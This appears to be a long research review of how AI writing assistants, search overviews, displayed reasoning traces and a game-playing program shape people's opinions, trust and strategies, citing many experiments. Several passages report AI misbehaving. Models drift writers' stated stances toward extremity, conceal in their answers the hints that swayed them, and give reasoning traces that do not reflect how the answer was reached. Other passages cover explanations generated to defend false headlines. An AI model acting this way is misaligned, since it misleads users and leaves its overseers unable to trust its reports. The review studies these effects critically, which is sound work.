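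Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The model continues whatever text it receives, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. Some of the correlation therefore reflects the writer's influence on the assistant. The random assignment in the 2023 experiment does show that the assistant's slant changed which topics people covered. But the evidence for the sequence of attention, agreement and adaptation relies heavily on what 19 people remembered thinking, and nobody has yet tested whether that sequence causes the change in attitude.

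### Assistants without a deliberate slant

Ordinary assistants can change how a person's opinion comes across even without a hidden instruction to attack social media. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the United Kingdom. In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

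They changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own for explaining their opinion to someone else, and about half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

On 0–100 scales, readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative when AI had helped them write. AI help also made the writers seem more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. These effects were largest when the model had only a numerical rating to work from, but they remained when it rewrote a complete paragraph.

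Röttger and colleagues tested whether a more forceful paragraph is a truer account of what its writer thinks. They compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' descriptions of themselves, and found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report what looks like the opposite effect. In their experiment, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The difference may come from the task. The British writers had already taken a position for the model to express. Someone who asks for help before taking a position may receive a balanced survey of the arguments and keep that balance in the essay. A model might therefore make some people sound more opinionated and others less.

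### Why writers kept text they objected to

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers which changes they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 100, the writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 on average and seeming more politically extreme at 35.0. Yet many had just approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme.

The first writers may not have known about the effect, so the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice. One version stated that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme and to make the person seem less open to changing it. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that not knowing about the effect is an unlikely explanation. But the notice described only a general tendency, so writers could have believed it without recognising the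 problem in the paragraph they were reading.

Another experiment, with 769 writers, suggests that people accept the exaggeration because it comes with qualities they want. The researchers had the models produce several versions of each paragraph, then used software trained on the earlier ratings to choose the version closest to the writer's own stance. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI text, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. The chosen paragraphs did less to make writers seem confident and clear, because readers who see a writer as extreme also tend to see that writer as confident and clear. Simply telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no statistically reliable effect.

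This gives developers a commercial reason to leave the exaggeration in place, and may help explain how it arose, since post-training rewards answers that people prefer.

### Effects on readers

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of such paragraphs on 8,798 more readers, 802 of whom played a game. Each player received 20 pence and chose how much to entrust to a paragraph's author. The researchers told them the author would receive triple whatever they entrusted and could return some of it. They entrusted 1.56 pence more, on average, to writers who had used AI.

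The other 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than unaided ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, but there was no reliable advantage where it had changed them least.

The researchers take this as a sign that distortion itself makes AI writing more persuasive, but they did not assign the amount of distortion at random. They compared the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest average changes across 20 qualities, including clarity and informativeness, with the 200 pairs with the smallest. The main experiment also found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak. A well-developed paragraph would persuade people more than a thin one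 even if it exaggerated nothing, so some of the 2.87 points may reflect that difference.

### More uniform writing

AI help also made the British writers seem more alike. Readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities measured. Writers who had seemed unsure came across as much more confident, while those who had already seemed sure came across as only slightly more so. The three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways, so switching to a rival product would probably not restore much variety.

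*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) measured uniformity in the text itself, using more than 880,000 texts. In one part, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text and compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

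They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21–50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the usual spread between texts shrank by about 11–29%. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise in variance when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers found a similar trend in published writing. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined in Reddit stories, scientific abstracts and local news, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of texts that a detector flagged as AI-written helped predict later variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news. As with Pew's counts of words on the web, the trend may come from texts that models wrote rather than from a change in how people write on their own.

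Rewriting also removed some clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict personal traits from people's writing, and its predictions became less accurate, though still better than chance, after a model had polished the text. The errors also tended to go in one direction. For example, the software misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse, and it tended to overestimate authors' ages.

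### Whether thought is narrowing too

Sourati and colleagues begin their paper with George Orwell's *1984*, in which a government cuts down the language to limit what people can think. Naaman, too, told Science News that AI can homogenise "also our thoughts". But a main finding of the rewriting experiment is that the texts kept their core content. Software turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, out of a maximum of 1.

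Abdulhai and colleagues used a similar technique, with less reassuring results. They had models revise essays from 2021 and found that the models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. The models' revisions mostly shifted the essays in the same direction, while people's own revisions of the same essays changed the meaning less and in more varied directions.

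These findings are compatible because each rewritten essay can stay close to its original while all of them drift slightly in one direction. A rewrite can also score high on similarity despite a small change that matters, such as deleting "overall" from a claim about social media. A polished text may therefore keep its main points but lose some of its author's emphasis or doubt.

Neither result shows that people's thinking has narrowed. In the rewriting experiment, models revised finished texts and the writers never saw the new versions, so the revisions could not have changed what the writers thought. Autocomplete is more likely to narrow thinking, because people see its suggestions while they are still forming their ideas. The 2023 essays covered a smaller range of topics, which is some evidence of this, but the researchers had built the assistants to argue for one side.

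The attitude surveys are the best evidence that an assistant can affect what people think after they stop writing. They don't show that opinions are converging, because the favourable and critical assistants moved their users' opinions apart. Opinions would become more uniform only if most people used assistants that leaned the same way. Researchers could test whether ideas are becoming more uniform by randomly assigning people to write with or without an ordinary assistant for several months, then comparing the range of ideas in what they write alone.

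Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. This may protect his ideas better than his wording. The British writers had also stated their own opinions before they saw the AI paragraph, and most still chose the version that made them sound more certain.

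## AI summaries that readers meet when looking something up

Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts first doesn't much help someone who has no view yet. A person who types "what should I know about raw milk?" into a search engine usually wants information, and often gets a few paragraphs written by a language model before the first link. Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the browsing of 1,065 people in the United States in January and February 2026, and found that about 42% of their Google searches returned one. Readers have less reason to expect persuasion from a summary than from a campaign message, and they see none of the reasoning behind the summary.

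### One-sided summaries of a balanced page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether such summaries change people's views on four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. In April 2025, they showed each of 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about one of these topics. The page listed four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Each result had a headline, a short extract and an invented web address.

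About 400 people, the control group, saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told the model to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. The benefit summary for raw milk mentioned easier digestion, fewer childhood allergies, a stronger immune system and nutrients that pasteurisation reduces. The harm summary mentioned dangerous bacteria, paralysis, kidney failure and bird flu. According to the researchers, all of these claims came from the results on the page, so the control group could read them too.

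Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. They also rated how likely they were to consume it and how strongly they supported a policy restricting it. The table gives the average difference from the control group in scale points, with standard deviations in brackets. A minus sign means a less favourable view.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
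|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25 SD) | −0.40 (0.27 SD) |
| Intention to consume | +0.15 (0.09 SD), not reliable | −0.35 (0.21 SD) |
| Policy | +0.06 (0.04 SD), not reliable | −0.34 (0.23 SD) |

According to the paper, the question in the policy row measures support for restrictions. But the harm summaries lowered the scores, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries affected all three outcomes, based on a test that combined the benefit and harm summaries. When tested separately, the harm summaries reliably affected every outcome, while the benefit summaries reliably affected only attitudes. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between the sizes of the two effects, so the study does not establish that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

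Attitudes shifted slightly more than in the 2023 autocomplete experiment, although people here wrote nothing and had the opposing claims on the same page. Xu and colleagues suggest that readers used the summary as a shortcut. The summary also repeated one side's claims, which may have added to the effect. The experiment included no balanced summary and no human-written one, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on AI, and a journalist's one-sided summary might have shifted attitudes just as much.

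The benefit summaries had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic. Their effect on attitudes shrank by about 0.19 points for each additional point on a six-point familiarity scale. Familiarity did not reliably change the effect of the harm summaries. The benefit summaries also had more effect on people who trusted AI more. Their effect on attitudes grew by 0.25 points for each additional point of trust. The harm summaries changed attitudes about equally at all levels of trust, but they had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI more.

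These differences are less certain than the main result. The researchers could not assign trust or familiarity at random, and they asked about both after people had seen the page, which may have affected the answers.

### Where the summary appears

Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top made attitudes a further 0.26 points less favourable. Position did not reliably affect people's intentions or policy views, or change the effect of the benefit summaries on attitudes.

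In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product pages to study the order of information more closely. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings.

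An AI summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points toward its verdict when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants gave more weight to the reviews, and one explained, "I listen to people over AI." The researchers had predicted that the summary would carry more weight.

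Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. In the researchers' statistical model, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points if people read it first, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. Sellers write descriptions to make products attractive, so participants may have started with a good opinion that had little room to improve. The summaries were also unusually one-sided. The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and reversed individual judgements by hand, for example changing a camera's autofocus from fast to slow.

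In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. Participants seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence, though a shopper may change their mind because of a summary and still find the reviews more helpful for confirming it.

### How a slant can arise without intent

The researchers in both experiments introduced the slant deliberately. A model can also change a text's slant when someone asks only for a summary, because it has to leave out most of the details and choose words for the rest.

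Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often AI summaries change the sentiment of the original text. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

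In one review, a customer calls a Samsung tablet "fun" and "useful" for the price, praises its apps and custom home pages, and describes it as fast, light and attractive. The customer also complains about the small storage, connection, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the customisation and apps, then lists the storage, connection and battery problems and ends with the return. It leaves out the tablet's price, speed and look. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative.

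Nothing in this summary is false, and it could be a fair account of the customer's verdict. The change of label shows a change of emphasis, which may or may not mislead readers. Some labels may have changed only because a text was close to the border between two categories. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare.

The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3-mini, all released in 2023 or 2024. For product reviews, the rate was 34.5% for Phi-3-mini and between 14.5% and 16% for the other three. For interviews, it ranged from 21.9% to 26.2%. Telling Llama 3 to avoid changing the sentiment barely affected its rate, which rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

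A more recent study of widely used products had more favourable results. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet to collect 41,331 summaries of articles from 15 American news outlets. They had language models rate most qualities of the articles and summaries. The browsers toned down the slant of 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and about 95% of neutral articles had neutral summaries. The browsers also reduced the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it.

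Toning an article down also changes its framing, since a reader who sees a calm summary of an angry article may not learn how strongly its author objects. The browsers treated the two American parties differently. Their summaries were more neutral than the original for 41% of articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 23% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. After examining examples, Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles may express support and hostility in different ways, some of which are easier to lose in a summary. If so, summaries could favour one party even when the tool has no political bias.

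### A model's default slant and a requested one

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a slant nobody requested can affect readers. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

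The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For one of these, the researchers instructed it to act as a historian and teacher and didn't mention politics. For the other two, they gave it either liberal or conservative opinions, based on survey data, and had it write from that perspective. They report that all the AI versions were factually accurate.

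After each text, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of the default AI version averaged 3.57 (0.14 SD higher). Asking the AI for a liberal slant raised the average to 3.67 (0.28 SD above Wikipedia), and asking for a conservative slant lowered it to 3.36 (0.13 SD below). The default slant therefore moved answers about half as far as the requested liberal slant, and about as far as the requested conservative slant moved them in the other direction.

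Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That description makes a difference of a tenth of a point sound larger than it is, since all four averages fall between those two positions on the scale. Wikipedia may also have a slant, so the comparison shows how GPT-4o differs from Wikipedia, not how far either is from neutral.

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative version had a reliable effect only on conservatives. The default version had no reliable effect on any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis moderately supported the conclusion that the default version had no effect within these groups. That is hard to reconcile with its effect on the whole sample, and makes the evidence for default slant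 weaker than the evidence for requested slant.

GPT-4o also tended to write liberal-framed accounts of events similar to these two, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. GPT-4o is now an old model, and other models may have different defaults.

### Evidence from real searches and purchases

All three experiments on readers measured opinions soon after a single session, so they do not show that any change lasted. The search experiment also differed from an ordinary search because participants had not chosen the topic and could not click on the results.

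Agarwal and Sen built a browser extension that people ran on their own computers. It removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results when they could see it and 0.61 when the extension hid it. The overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%, which they revised to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket. Hiding the overviews did not change how people rated their search experience.

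Readers seldom check an overview's sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of browsing by 900 Americans, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. In the Amazon experiment, reviews could correct the impression left by a summary, but the researchers showed everyone those reviews. A searcher who stops at the overview doesn't see anything that could correct it. Real overviews could therefore have more influence than the mock ones, but they may also have less, because nobody has instructed Google's model to present only one side.

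An experiment with car shoppers shows that the framing of a summary can affect real decisions. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes their work with an Asian car-sales website that randomly varied the review summaries it showed to 152,634 shoppers between November 2024 and August 2025. Among shoppers who saw no label about who had written the summary, 2.51% of car views led to a request for a dealer appointment when the summary gave strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70% when it gave only strengths. That is about two more requests per 1,000 views. The difference in purchases between the two kinds of summary was not statistically reliable. Without any summary, the rate of appointment requests was 2.49%, so a balanced summary made almost no difference.

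Appointments measure behaviour, and shoppers may have booked them without forming a lasting opinion of the car. Karell argues in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that modest effects on opinion could compound if people often ask chatbots for facts. They could if the answers keep leaning the same way, but each answer might also add less than the one before, or people might forget most of them. Researchers could test this by using an extension like Agarwal and Sen's to hide overviews from some participants for several months, then asking everyone about the topics they had searched for.

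## Explanations and reasoning shown beside an answer

A search summary gives readers conclusions without the steps behind them, but many chatbots now show some of their reasoning. A model trained to reason writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, and the reader may see all of it, a summary or none of it. A model can also answer first and then write an explanation defending that answer. Either kind of text could help a reader notice a mistake, or make a mistaken answer more convincing.

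### A hiring decision with one fact the AI lacks

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula using all three determined the correct decision. Participants could learn from ten past decisions. They first judged each candidate without help, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct judgement.

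For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality score. For the next 20, the researchers gave the score only to the participants and told them that the AI did not have it. Personality had the largest weight in the formula, so people who used the score well could beat the AI.

One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs, each with a separate reason for the recommendation. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.

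| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | Agreement with the AI, next 20 candidates | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they knew the personality score, and their decisions improved. But people who saw reasoning still agreed with it about four points more often than those who saw none. The group without reasoning gained 18.2 points from knowing the score. That gain was 11% smaller with brief reasoning and 18% smaller with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues call this reduction crowding out.

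The formula gives education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. One candidate in the study scored 1 for education and 3 for experience, which adds up to 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Suppose that a total of 11.1, the score of someone with 3 for everything, means an even chance that hiring is correct. If the AI's recommendation is in effect based on an average personality score of 3, the candidate's total is 4.6 + 4.5 = 9.1. This is 2 below the even point, so the chance that hiring is correct is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. For a participant who knows that the personality score is 5, the total is 4.6 + 7.5 = 12.1 and the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

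The AI's reasoning for rejecting this candidate cited a past applicant with the same experience and much better education who did not get the job. That rejection did happen, but a poor personality score may explain it. Suppose participants face 100 candidates like this one, and reading such reasoning reduces the number of times they overrule the AI from 60 to 50. They are right 73% of the time when they overrule it and 27% when they follow it, so their expected number of correct decisions falls from about 55 to 50. They still know the personality score but give it too little weight.

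The loss may be smaller than the table suggests. The gain is a comparison between the two sets of candidates, so it also shrinks if people do better on the first set. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, because following the AI was then usually the better choice.

The researchers also had a model condense Gemini's raw trace before displaying it. For the longer version, they asked for three reasons that supported the decision, written as if the author were still working it out. The experiment therefore tested a one-sided argument written to resemble reasoning in progress. A trace that kept the doubts and false starts might have had a different effect.

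### Judging answers that readers cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation, including full reasoning traces. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

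The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correct judgements |
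|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. This is true of the one-sided argument but not of the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest with no explanation (47.3%), lower with a trace (41.9%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%).

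People caught the most errors when they saw arguments on both sides, but the evidence for this is weak. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers in each format is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on the difference between two formats is roughly 14 percentage points. None of the observed differences is that large.

People preferred explanations that were less informative. Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although the argument had played no part in producing that answer. They said the same of the AI's actual reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers and judged them correctly two-thirds of the time. A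 confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning that an answer could be wrong, and a tidy summary could remove that warning.

Some errors in an AI's reasoning are harder to notice than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene, along with step-by-step reasoning that often contained a planted error. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a crucial step missing. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Confident wording such as "definitely" made people less likely to report an error, but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

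Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning that models produced without tampering. In the hiring task, the AI's reasoning also left out personality fit, and participants gave it too little weight even though the researchers had pointed it out.

### Explanations that defend a false claim

Someone who wants to mislead people can ask a model to justify a falsehood. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested this with 589 Americans. Each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI, and could then revise the rating. Some participants saw only a label calling the headline true or false, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The feedback was deceptive for some headlines. To produce a deceptive explanation, the researchers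 had GPT-3 complete "This is FALSE because" for a true headline or "This is TRUE because" for a false one.

According to the paper's regression, people's average belief rating for false headlines was 1.68 after an honest label, 2.39 after a deceptive label and 2.64 after a deceptive label with an explanation. For true headlines, the averages were 3.62, 2.61 and 2.36. Most of the change therefore came from the deceptive label, and adding an explanation moved belief about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction.

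Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The paper reports differences of 0.40 and 0.29 points, which are for true and false headlines according to its text, but for trivia and headlines according to its table. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations had more effect because falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people had already judged the headlines correctly, so an honest explanation gave them little reason to change their rating.

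The researchers also examined whether an explanation had to be logically valid to work. An explanation is valid if the label would have to be correct whenever the explanation is true. One of their examples is a headline that calls vaccine production the leading cause of the climate crisis. Defending the headline on the grounds that vaccine factories emit greenhouse gases would be invalid, because they could do so and still be a minor source. The explanation that they emit more than any other source would be valid but false.

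Invalid explanations were an estimated 0.35 points less effective than valid ones for false headlines. Validity made no reliable difference for true headlines, so a merely plausible reason seems to have been enough to make people doubt them. This analysis is less reliable than the main one because the researchers say it covers only headlines with explanations, but their table includes all 11,780 ratings.

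Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This might help with some deceptive explanations, but not with valid arguments from false premises, which misled people more about false headlines. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. Participants also could not question the AI, unlike people who debate a conspiracy theory with a chatbot.

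### Why a displayed trace may differ from what produced the answer

The text displayed beside an answer may not be the model's reasoning trace, though it is natural to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries. Some chatbots instead display statements about their aims. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot showed a short "thought" for five seconds before it gave advice on a personal problem. People saw the chatbot as trustworthy and competent when the thought mentioned expert guidance and evidence, although the researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every condition.

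The final answer can also leave out an influence that the trace mentions. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the models chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Only the trace contained words related to the hint in 55.4% of these cases, with a range of 19.6% to 94.7% across models. In another 11.8%, neither the trace nor the visible answer contained such words. Young searched for keywords, so a match does not necessarily mean that the text acknowledged the hint's influence.

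Even a complete reasoning trace may have little effect on the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that small models had solved, changed one written step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the answer depended on the written steps, the changed step should often have led to a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The written steps therefore seem to matter more on problems that are harder for the model. A correct answer after a changed step is more difficult to interpret, because the model may have answered without using the step or may have corrected it.

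Readers should therefore treat a trace as an argument for the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it. If they can check every step, as in a short proof, it doesn't matter whether the model reached the answer that way. Otherwise, a convincing trace is evidence for the answer only to the extent that right answers come with convincing traces more often than wrong ones do. In the exam experiment, traces helped only a little. Of the answers people accepted, 58% were right when they saw a trace and 53% were right when they saw only the answer.

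Checking sources may help more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research suggesting that access to sources can help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they support a claim only weakly.

### Radiologists who could check the steps

The case for showing reasoning is strongest when readers are experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

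Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five improved accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the steps followed it about 30% of the time, compared with 63% to 80% for those who saw it as the first item on a list and 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list, not with little or no explanation. The clearer difference was that radiologists who saw the steps followed correct diagnoses more often, particularly when the explanation contained errors.

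GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when the researchers asked for steps (80% of cases) than when they did not (75%). The steps still showed a benefit after one statistical adjustment for this difference. That benefit disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

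GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better, on average, if they had agreed with it more. In the hiring task, more agreement was harmful because people had important information that the AI lacked. The radiologists had only the scans and description given to GPT-4, but a doctor who has examined the patient may know something that is missing from the model's reasoning.

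## Unfamiliar strategies that people learned from machines

A radiologist can accept GPT-4's diagnosis without learning anything that would help with the next patient. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn a method from a machine, use it on new problems without the machine, and pass it on to others. The machine was a small game-playing program, not a language model. It wrote no text, so the 1,155 participants could learn only from moves.

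### A game in which early losses pay

Each player moved through a network of 12 points with 30 links between them. Taking a link changed the player's score by −50, 0, +100, +200 or +400. Players had ten moves to earn as much as possible, and they could see only the links leading out of their current position and the places they had already visited.

Suppose a player starts with a choice between a +200 link and a −50 link. The +200 link leads to more +200 links, so a player who takes them for all ten moves earns 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The −50 link leads to two more −50 links and then to +400 links, so that route earns 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points. The table shows the running totals.

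| After move | Taking +200 every time | Taking three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 4 | 800 | 250 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 650 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The route with early losses stays behind until the seventh move, so someone who tries one or two losses sees no sign that they will lead to a better result. Most people didn't try any when they practised alone, and they completed 1,785 routes without a loss, while random moves would have produced only 51 such routes. Players who had six practice rounds avoided losses more as the rounds went on.

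The program learned by trial and error. It estimated the long-run value of each move as the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the best move after it. Once it had reached a +400 link, its estimate for the −50 link leading there rose, and then so did its estimate for the link before that. It first settled on avoiding losses, as people did, and switched to the better strategy only with more practice. It trained for about five minutes, roughly as long as people had to practise, but played 20,000 rounds in that time.

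### Five generations of players

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three trained programs joined five people in the first generation, and all later generations were human.

Players in the first generation practised alone and then recorded their solutions to four networks. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. They watched a replay of the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network alone. After doing this for four networks, they recorded solutions to four new ones for the next generation, so memorising a particular route did not help.

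Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy of taking early losses, and it spread to four others. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept it in every generation, and the other six lost it. The researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so a single skilled player was enough.

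The strategy spread because players chose their demonstrators by score. Overall, 86.7% of learners picked the top scorer among their five candidates. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners picked a machine, and everyone in the last generation had learned through a chain of demonstrators that began with a machine.

The benefit shrank over time. In the first generation of learners, mixed populations averaged about 1,887 points and human-only populations 1,482, a lead of 405. By the last generation, the averages were 1,815 and 1,586, a lead of 229. The average of 1,815 suggests that many players in the mixed populations were not using the strategy, or not using it well.

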